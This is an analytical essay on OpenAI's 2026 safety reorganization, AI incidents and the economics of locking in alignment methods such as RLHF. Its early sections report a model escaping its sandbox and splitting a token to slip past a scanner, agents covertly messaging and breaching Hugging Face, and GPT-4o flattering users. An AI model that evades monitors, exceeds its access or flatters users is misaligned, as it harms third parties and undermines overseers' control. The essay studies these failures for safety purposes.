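OpenAI may also have had less principled motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it called the Preparedness change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described that summer's departures as an overdue clear-out of weak leaders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had given a more personal reason for earlier departures, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI's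 safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). These explanations don't rule out Chen's, since a company can believe in integration and also want to save money.

### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's best evidence for keeping safety work close to new models comes from a model it had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that could work on a problem for very long periods without help. It had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed.

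In one case the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement and had been told to post the result only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries to a public GitHub page. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to block such submissions. It spent an hour finding a way out and then posted its entry. Earlier models had stopped at this kind of obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

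In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to get them from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

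Both cases exposed weaknesses in tests designed for shorter tasks. If a sandbox takes an hour to defeat, a model that gives up after five minutes will pass the test. A monitor that checks each action separately may approve every step of a sequence that a person would have stopped.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built new evaluations from the observed failures. Its staff found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made it behave better in actual use. They had noticed that models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, so they trained this one to remember them. They also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, after which the user decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

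OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged the missed ones to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop. It timed out before running, so its severity depends on whether one counts the attempt or the result.

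OpenAI didn't publish a catch rate, and a replay of known failures can't show how many new kinds the monitor would miss. The replays were also inexact because the model didn't always behave the same way twice. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. Despite the limits of its testing, the company had turned failures that nobody had listed in advance into tests that other people could run, which is how codification often begins. Microsoft's specialists had similarly learned by watching developers use their early methods.

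The timing weakens this argument for the July reorganization. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, so it probably did most of the work before Glaese took over the safety teams. Its staff evidently had enough access under the old arrangement to find and fix the failures.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the same day, 20 July, OpenAI's investigators linked suspicious activity on the company's own systems to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had carried out the break-in.

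OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments, but the agents began using Artifactory to exchange messages. On 26 May, one of them used Artifactory to reach the internet.

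A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused Artifactory to fail, but the leaders who handled the failure didn't know about the message board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

The evaluation that led to the break-in asked agents to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from those 198. Some agents searched for answers on other companies' computers. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed and used them, along with previously unknown software flaws, to spread through the company's servers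 between 11 and 13 July.

By then, most of the agents had already worked out the correct answer from the evaluation's public code. They kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI already had safeguards that could have helped, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning during many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, its researchers had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind, so the version available in July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall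 more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

Many American manufacturers in the 1930s similarly left a tested quality method unused. A written method prevents failures only if somebody is required to apply it and somebody notices when they don't. Supporters of integration could argue that safety staff who helped plan the evaluations would have insisted on monitoring, while critics could argue that a single team responsible for every safeguard would have found the gap.

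The timing doesn't show that the reorganization caused the break-in. The message board and the first missed warning date from May, about two months before the safety teams moved under Glaese, and the Preparedness change came after the break-in. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization when the escapes came to light. The reorganization may have made it harder to respond, but the timing alone isn't evidence that it did.

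### Pressure to release on time

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives months before the break-in to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

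The New York Times saw the messages, and OpenAI later admitted to the same gap in monitoring, so this account is stronger than most anonymous complaints. It shows why moving safety staff closer to development may not be enough. These employees found the problem early and told people with the power to fix it, but they had no authority to stop the tests themselves. The account doesn't prove that the delay their proposals might have caused would have prevented the break-in.

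OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This makes it easier to stop a run because the responder doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. The company also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These rules resemble Western Electric's instructions for how a shop should respond to a control chart alarm.

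### Who can object to a launch?

Critics of the July reorganization argued that a safety team that reports to a research executive is less independent, and less able to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

Suppose Glaese's evaluators want two more weeks to test a model and her researchers want to release it now. If the evaluators reported to somebody else, the disagreement would probably reach the chief executive, who would hear from both sides. Under the new arrangement Glaese can settle it herself, which is quicker, and she may well understand the evidence better than he does. But if she gets it wrong, her superiors may not learn that there was a disagreement.

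OpenAI still has other checks. Its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee have oversight responsibilities. How much they help depends on the information they receive, and for an unreleased model, most of that has to come from people inside the company.

The Next Web raised a different objection to the Preparedness change, arguing that no single team now had the whole picture of catastrophic risk. This matters because some dangers involve more than one specialty. At Hugging Face, the agents were skilled at finding software flaws, willing to use them without permission, and able to work together through a channel nobody had approved. A cyber specialist might have tested their skill and an alignment researcher might have tested their willingness, without either considering what would happen when hundreds of such agents shared their discoveries.

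OpenAI responds that all the subject leads report to Jain, so one person can combine their findings. But she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems, and a dedicated team would have more time to look for connections between subjects. However, a central team evidently doesn't guarantee that warnings get through, since OpenAI still had its Preparedness team in May, when one group's observations didn't reach the leaders who later needed them.

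The reorganized OpenAI did slow down over the summer. In August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach its highest level of concern for cyber capabilities, and it moved some of the testing into more isolated environments. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold late that month. So safety concerns could still delay a model after the July change. But these decisions came within weeks of a break-in that had made headlines around the world. A delay to a valuable launch because of a problem only OpenAI's staff knew about would be better evidence.

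### Learning from failures that can't be undone

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything. It therefore favours "iterative deployment", in which a company gives a few people access to a model, watches what happens, withdraws it if necessary and uses each failure to improve the next version.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thinks this approach has failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued in The Atlantic that a company that fixes problems only after they appear is bound to have more of them. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several layers of protection keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster.

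Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers also learned much of what they know from accidents, so their history doesn't show that a new field can avoid learning this way. Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that can't be reversed. OpenAI could close an unauthorized contest entry, though people would still remember it, and Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. If people permanently lost control of a highly capable system, they couldn't correct the failure in a later version. Iterative deployment depends on keeping each failure small enough to recover from, but in July OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI found out.

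### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI and that had investigated the break-in from outside. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*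 (2026).

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules about sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but gives no details. Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right.

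Whoever is right, the dispute matters to the case for integration because safety researchers who work beside model developers often see problems first. They can act as a check on those developers only if they can tell people outside the team, and sometimes outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that this freedom to speak to outsiders is a safety mechanism and that their former colleagues are now afraid to use it. A company needs to protect its secrets, but employees can follow a confidentiality rule only if they know what it forbids.

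Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators more access, and the three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing the contracts. These assessors would be less exposed to pressure from OpenAI's managers than its own staff are, though OpenAI could still pressure them by threatening to end their access.

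## Does adoption by product teams freeze immature methods?

When safety specialists join the teams that build models, their methods become part of a production process that many other people depend on. Critics of early absorption expect those methods to freeze, because replacing them would take too much work. Economists have a simple model of how this happens, and they have argued since the 1980s about how often it does.

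### How an early lead can beat a better method

The economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a simplified version of an example from his 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, two methods do the same job. After n earlier adoptions, method A gives its next user a benefit of 10 + n, and method B gives a benefit of 4 + 3n.

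The first adopter can get 10 from method A or 4 from method B, and picks A. The second can get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has used B yet. The gap widens with each adoption, so every later adopter also picks A. Yet after more than three adoptions, B would yield more than A does after the same number. After four, A yields 14, but B would have yielded 16 if those four adopters had chosen it.

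If everyone had chosen B from the start, the early users would have got less than they would have from A. The first seven adopters would get 91 in total from either method, and B would pull ahead with the eighth. Switching later is harder to justify. After ten adoptions of A, moving everyone who follows to B raises the total only if more than 17 adoptions are still to come, and each further adoption of A raises that threshold by one.

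In this example A always wins. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) also shows how chance can determine which method wins. Suppose half the adopters get 4 more from A, the other half get 4 more from B, and each adoption adds 1 to a method's payoff. At first everyone picks the method they prefer, so the lead depends on the order in which people arrive. If A gets five adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and B gains no more users. Someone who knew everybody's preferences but not the order of arrival couldn't predict which method would win.

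Arthur kept the mathematics simple by assuming that adopters can't wait, that later adoptions don't affect what they get, and that nobody owns either technology. His critics later focused on these assumptions.

### The submarine reactor that went ashore

Nuclear power is one of the best-known real examples. Most power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use heavy water, or graphite and gas. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water is inferior to other designs and dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines.

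Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose light water before his studies of the alternatives were complete. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric then offered utilities light-water plants at a fixed price, and American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Experience made the design cheaper, as in Arthur's model. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second by another 4%.

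It is less clear that anyone made an avoidable mistake, because the available cost estimates favoured light water. A 1954 summary of cost studies put electricity from one light-water design at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, the cheapest of the group, and electricity from a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. Its author warned that even this difference might be within the margin of uncertainty.

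The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) explains that federal policy directed the development of civilian reactors and encouraged utilities to invest in them, so the utilities were not independent buyers. The Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after World War II, and on average it spent around 40% of its research budget on power reactors.

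The case is still a useful warning for alignment, because the first user's needs differed from those of later users. Rickover had to fit a reactor inside a submarine, and power companies inherited a design that started with that requirement. An AI company could choose an alignment method because it makes a chatbot pleasant to use, then find that it has no other method ready for a system whose work people can't check.

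### How often do people get stuck with the worse choice?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that warnings about lock-in confuse three cases. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, because the alternatives were no better. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In the third, people keep to a worse path even though somebody knew, or could have known, that a better one was worth the cost of reaching it. Only the third is a remediable error, and they argue that convincing examples of it are missing.

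They expect such errors to be rare because anyone who knows about a better technology can make money from it. In the example above, the owner of B could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 and the second slightly more than 3 to choose it. B would then match A without further payments, and the owner could recover the money from later users. After ten adoptions of A, the same tactic would cost about 51, spread over six adopters, which may still be worthwhile if many users are yet to come.

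Buyers of video recorders could see what they gained from VHS, and Sony's head start with Betamax didn't stop them switching. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Sony virtually monopolized the American market for almost two years. VHS machines then arrived with a four-hour recording time and outsold Betamax within months. The case is supposed to show the opposite, a worse format driving out a better one, but in four magazine comparisons of picture quality, VHS won two, Betamax won one and the other found no difference.

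An AI company trains every version of its models, so it bears the burden of changing a method and later receives the benefit. That might make freezing rarer still, but the manager of the next release may see only the burden. If executives judge that manager by the next launch, the manager is in the position of Arthur's first adopter, who can get 10 from A or 4 from B. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their finding to private markets and added that less is known about other settings, which arguably include decisions inside a firm.

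The payoffs of an untried alignment method are also unknown. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a later model by Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and also shows how good it is. Individual users run too few trials because others also benefit from what they learn, while someone responsible for the whole group would run more. A company that wants to avoid freezing immature methods therefore needs someone with a budget for trying methods that look worse at first.

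### What makes a training method expensive to replace?

In an AI company, "adoption" can mean training one more model with a method. Each time, staff learn how to use the method and build more of their work around it.

A company might train its assistant by asking people which of two answers is better, with a data pipeline, the software that collects these choices and prepares them for training. A new method might need experts to correct each step of a long answer, and the pipeline has no place for such corrections. The company may also have a contract with a supplier that has trained hundreds of people to compare answers, but few of them can check a proof or review a large program. Its reward model, which scores answers, would also be much less useful if the new method didn't use scores.

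Regression tests create a less obvious problem. Engineers run them to check that a new version hasn't become worse at anything the old one did well, but people write these tests for failures they already know about. If a new method prevents a failure the tests don't cover, its score doesn't improve, while a small loss on anything they do cover shows up at once. Published commitments have a similar effect, because a company that has told customers or regulators it will run a particular test has to explain itself if it drops that test, even for a better one.

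Some of these costs lie outside the company. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. AI companies likewise benefit from a common method when software already supports it, research papers use it and job applicants know it.

But a good set of tests also helps teams find out faster whether a replacement works. Microsoft revised its mandatory SDL every year, so a mandatory method can still change. Whether the difficulty of switching is enough to freeze a method is a factual question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best test case, because it began as alignment research and became a standard part of making commercial chatbots.

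### How RLHF works

Many qualities that people want from an assistant, such as tact, are hard to define but fairly easy to recognize. Most people can choose the more tactful of two replies, and RLHF uses such choices to train models.

Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it first on examples of good answers. They then have it write several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. From thousands of these choices, the engineers train a reward model to give each answer a score, r. The scores stand for the chance that a person would prefer one answer to another:

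chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will choose the first. If the first scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the model's scores whenever its predictions differ from what people chose.

The assistant then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If training did nothing else, the assistant could drift towards strange text that happens to fool the reward model. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and train the assistant to maximize

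score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Here β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1 and the assistant becomes 20 times as likely to give a certain answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The change is then worthwhile only if that answer scores more than 0.3 above the alternatives.

The penalty slows the drift but can't correct the reward model. If people prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and the assistant learns to sound confident.

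### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the idea was practical. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. The researchers used about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make, to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

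The same project exposed the method's main weakness. The researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to grasp a ball. Instead, the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and the people judging the clips approved because it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Christiano regarded RLHF as a first step. He explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so few were interested in what would go wrong with it. He wanted to get RLHF working so that people would study its failures. His colleague Geoffrey Irving hoped to move on to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

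By 2020 OpenAI's researchers were using RLHF to train models to write summaries that people preferred to those from ordinary training. They also found that people liked the summaries less if they optimised the model too strongly for the reward model's scores. Some members of the team then began applying the method to products. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November and had 100 million monthly users by January, according to an estimate quoted in the discussion of Christiano's essay.

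So specialists had spent about five years on the method before it reached the public on this scale. They had documented the procedure, but not how often it generally produces a misaligned model. They had also known since the simulated hand experiment that the method rewards looking good. If product adoption freezes immature methods, this one should have changed little since 2022.

### What changed and what stayed

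Much of the early method for training assistants on human judgments changed quickly. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method in which an AI model, instead of people, compares answers for harmfulness using written principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a way to train an assistant on people's choices without building a separate reward model, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now train models to follow long published documents, whereas early raters mostly worked from internal instructions.

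Verifiable rewards changed the method most. When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code with tests, engineers can reward the model for being right without anyone having to judge the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model largely this way in January 2025. Its researchers avoided learned reward models for mathematics and programming because a model can learn to exploit them and retraining them would complicate the process. They still used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check.

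| Part of the method | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Common practice in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judges | People | People | People, AI models and automatic checks |
| The standard | The rater's idea of the task | The company's labelling instructions | Published specifications as well as internal instructions |
| What the judge sees | Short video clips | Text answers | Answers, and often long series of actions |
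| How judgments reach the model | Training towards a learned score | Training towards a learned score | Training towards a mixture of scores, many of them still learned |

The loop at the bottom of the table has stayed. The model produces something, a judge rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. OpenAI, describing its practice in 2025, said it rated answers on whether they were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec and popular with users, then reinforced the ones that rated highly. Companies have added stages that don't involve ratings, such as Anthropic's training on texts about the character a model should have, but they have not replaced the loop.

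Adoption by product teams has not frozen the whole of RLHF. Companies that sell models replaced its judges, its standards and sometimes its reward model within about three years, often while the old version was making them a lot of money. That pace does not seem slow, although nobody has compared it with how fast an isolated research unit would have changed the same parts.

### Has the loop survived because it is good?

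The loop is frozen only if the cost of change keeps companies from using a better alternative that exists or could be found. Christiano thinks the explanation is more ordinary, and that the simplest plausible way to align a model is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the ones they judge best. More ambitious proposals such as debate keep this loop and improve the judge.

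Christiano also considers the objection that RLHF "covers up problems", which is close to the worry about freezing. If a model behaves well on the surface, companies may never look for a deeper fix. He replies that without RLHF companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder tricks, and that it is too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people into deep solutions. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak judge, to study the faults it conceals. This answer is reasonable about what researchers can do, but less convincing on whether a company will fund that work once customers have stopped complaining.

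Christiano's essay started a long argument about whether RLHF's success depended on an early push from alignment researchers. One commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had brought an extra $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano thought the free chat interface mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He guessed that $10 billion, if it was 2% to 5% of one year's investment, would have brought highly capable AI forward by less than a week. He also thought someone else would probably have used RLHF, since he believed the head of the team that built ChatGPT would have arrived at it or something equally good.

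This matters for freezing because Arthur's two examples have different implications. If any competent company would have ended up with RLHF, chance and a small head start don't explain RLHF's position. If training on good examples would have worked as well, the early lead may explain a lot. The commenter offered Microsoft's first Bing chatbot as evidence that it wouldn't have. The chatbot was notorious for insulting users, and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But he was relying on another person's guess about the training, so this is weak evidence.

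Christiano thought the best argument against his work's importance was that most follow-up methods didn't work that well on GPT-3. That also counts against the idea that adoption froze immature methods, at least in the early years, because companies can't be stuck with a worse method when the better one doesn't work well yet.

Nobody can refute the claim that nine years of work on a completely different approach would have produced something better by now, or use it as evidence, because it depends on what people would have learned from work they never did. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a similar claim, that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had spent the whole twentieth century improving batteries. On what is known today, the loop's persistence is at least as consistent with the method having no proven rival as with the method being frozen.

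### The update that flattered its users

A failure at OpenAI in 2025 points to a different danger. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

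According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

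A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery thousands of times over. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

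OpenAI tested the update with what it calls offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the old version. The users given the update seemed to like it. But the A/B test counted thumbs up, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that training had just increased, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

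No test that could affect the launch looked for sycophancy, although the Model Spec told the model to avoid it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but hadn't yet made it part of the release process. (The long-running model that escaped its sandbox a year later also got past the existing evaluations.)

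OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, and several said this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The company trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

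### A method that changed too easily

Adoption didn't freeze the method in this case. OpenAI changed it in a routine update, one of five major ones in less than a year, and reversed the whole update within days. The engineers could easily add users' ratings as another score because the training process already combined several. If changing the rewards had been slower and more expensive, the main reward signal might have continued to limit the flattery.

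More accurately, product measures had distorted the method. Engineers kept the loop but changed its target from answers that careful judges think are good to answers that users enjoy. Users' ratings are worth consulting, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they are also cheap to collect, plentiful and close to what a business wants, so a company will always be tempted to give them more weight.

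Bending is a stronger reason than freezing to be careful about which team controls an alignment method. But it doesn't show that a separate safety unit is the answer. OpenAI still had one in April 2025, more than a year before it put its safety teams under its research leadership, and the update went out anyway. The testers had doubts, but no rule gave those doubts any weight when the numbers were good. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. It also added tests for sycophancy.

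OpenAI found the fault quickly because users noticed it and complained. If the model had gone wrong in a way users liked and didn't notice, no complaints would have prompted a correction.

### Which part freezes, and how could anyone tell?

Companies readily change whatever they can compare on a measure they already trust. A mathematics score shows whether a new training algorithm helps, and verifiable rewards spread fast because the gains were easy to see. Companies have a weaker incentive to change the measures themselves. If a launch depends on a fixed group of tests, a method that prevents a failure those tests don't cover won't improve the results, so its owner can't persuade the manager the way B's owner persuaded the first adopters. The tests and the rules for using them are therefore the part of an alignment method most likely to freeze. A company can learn from its tests that its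 training algorithm is outdated, but it may not discover that the tests themselves are outdated until there is an accident.

The claim that adoption freezes immature methods is so far an inference from a few cases. The GPT-4o case supports it only in part, because OpenAI was still developing a sycophancy test and had not refused to pay for one. Evidence of freezing would be a company keeping a test that its staff knew was worse than an available replacement, in order to preserve comparisons with earlier results or keep a published promise.

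The loop of rating and reinforcing is harder to judge. A company could learn something by working on a rival method for several rounds before comparing the two. In Arthur's example, a single trial of each method gives 10 for A and 4 for B, and a sensible manager would stop testing there. Three trials give 10, 11 and 12 for A, and 4, 7 and 10 for B. B is still behind but is improving three times as fast. Real results are much noisier, and early progress often runs out, so a fair comparison might need a dozen rounds and more money than any product team would offer.

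New companies help test whether the cost of replacing an old pipeline keeps the RLHF loop in use, since they have no pipeline to replace. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, dropped learned judges wherever a program could do the checking but kept them for everything else. This suggests that replacement cost isn't what keeps the loop in use. But new companies also hire people who learned their trade on RLHF and use the same public tools, so earlier practice still influences them to some extent.

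The most direct evidence would be a company's record of the changes it turned down. A method has frozen if engineers kept it despite agreeing that an alternative was better, for example because the labelling contract had two years left or because switching would spoil the comparison with last year's model. Rejecting an alternative that performed worse in a fair trial doesn't count as freezing. Outsiders rarely see such records, but an assessor working inside the company could ask for them.

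## Does the move crowd out exploratory research?

A company can fairly test a rival alignment method only if someone has the time and computing power to work on it even though it looks worse at first. Opponents of moving alignment into product teams expect the move to crowd out such work. Two papers from 1991 explain how this could happen even if every manager values exploratory research.

### Uncertain, late and useful to somebody else

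March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, or trying new possibilities, from exploitation, or improving what already works. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to a different part of the organization. A team that spends a month making a misuse classifier more accurate sees the gain in that month's figures, which makes another month of the same work look worthwhile. If the team spends the month on a theory of why models deceive, it may have nothing to show, and its ideas may help another team years later. March argued that organizations that learn from experience therefore improve at exploitation faster than at exploration, and can become so good at an inferior activity that they never take up a better one.

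Suppose, for illustration, that a product fix succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 1, while an exploratory project succeeds 5% of the time and is worth 40. The expected values are 0.8 and 2.0, so the company should prefer exploration. But a manager who runs ten independent exploratory projects has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of having nothing to show at the next review, compared with about one in ten million for a manager who runs ten independent fixes.

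The company faces much less risk than any one manager does. If six managers each run ten exploratory projects, the chance that all 60 fail is about 5%. But if the company judges each manager separately, it will still discourage projects it would support as a group.

The manager's team also has to benefit from a success. If the team gets less than 40% of an exploratory project's value, its expected return falls below 0.8, and the product fix is better for the team. A reliable way to detect deception would help every team that trains a model, so the team that paid for it might get only a small share of the value.

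The odds are known in the example, but nobody knows them for alignment research. An enthusiast can justify almost any project by guessing a high enough value for success. A manager who seems short-sighted may sometimes have reasonable doubts about such guesses.

### Why it can help to have slow learners

March also built a simulation that suggests what might happen to researchers after they join a product team. It has 50 people, who each start with an opinion or no opinion on each of 30 yes-or-no questions, and an official view, which starts with no opinion on any of them. In each round, people adopt the official answer to a question with a certain probability. The official view moves towards the majority opinion among the people who are right more often than it is.

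Everyone eventually agrees, though not necessarily on the right answers. The group got the most answers right when the official view changed quickly but people adopted it slowly. People who adopt the official view at once can no longer correct it, because they share its mistakes.

March then mixed fast learners, who adopted the official answer 90% of the time, with slow ones, who did so 10% of the time. The mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before everyone agreed, the fast learners benefited from having slow ones around, but not vice versa. A person acting in their own interest therefore has no obvious reason to learn slowly.

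Alignment researchers who join a product team will probably adopt its assumptions faster than they would in a separate unit, so the simulation gives a reason to keep some of them apart. But unlike anyone in the simulation, alignment researchers can check their answers against reality by running experiments, and those who work beside the newest models may run better ones. That could make up for some of the lost disagreement, though we can't learn how much from the simulation.

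### Tasks that nobody can measure

Economists often discuss incentives using the example of teachers. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this worry into a general model of people who have several tasks. (They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating.)

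In a simplified version, an engineer spends t₁ hours fixing known failures and t₂ hours looking for unknown ones. The company rewards the two tasks at rates a₁ and a₂, and the effort costs her C, which depends only on her total hours. She chooses the hours that maximize

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If the company can't measure the search for unknown failures, a₂ is zero. Any reward for fixing known failures then draws all her attention to them, and a larger reward makes her work harder on the wrong mixture of tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither task, even when the company can measure one of them very well. Their result depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as researchers often do.

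Promotion and praise are rewards too, so a fixed salary doesn't solve the problem if the company promotes whoever helped with the last launch. The company can still encourage the search by removing the rewards for competing work.

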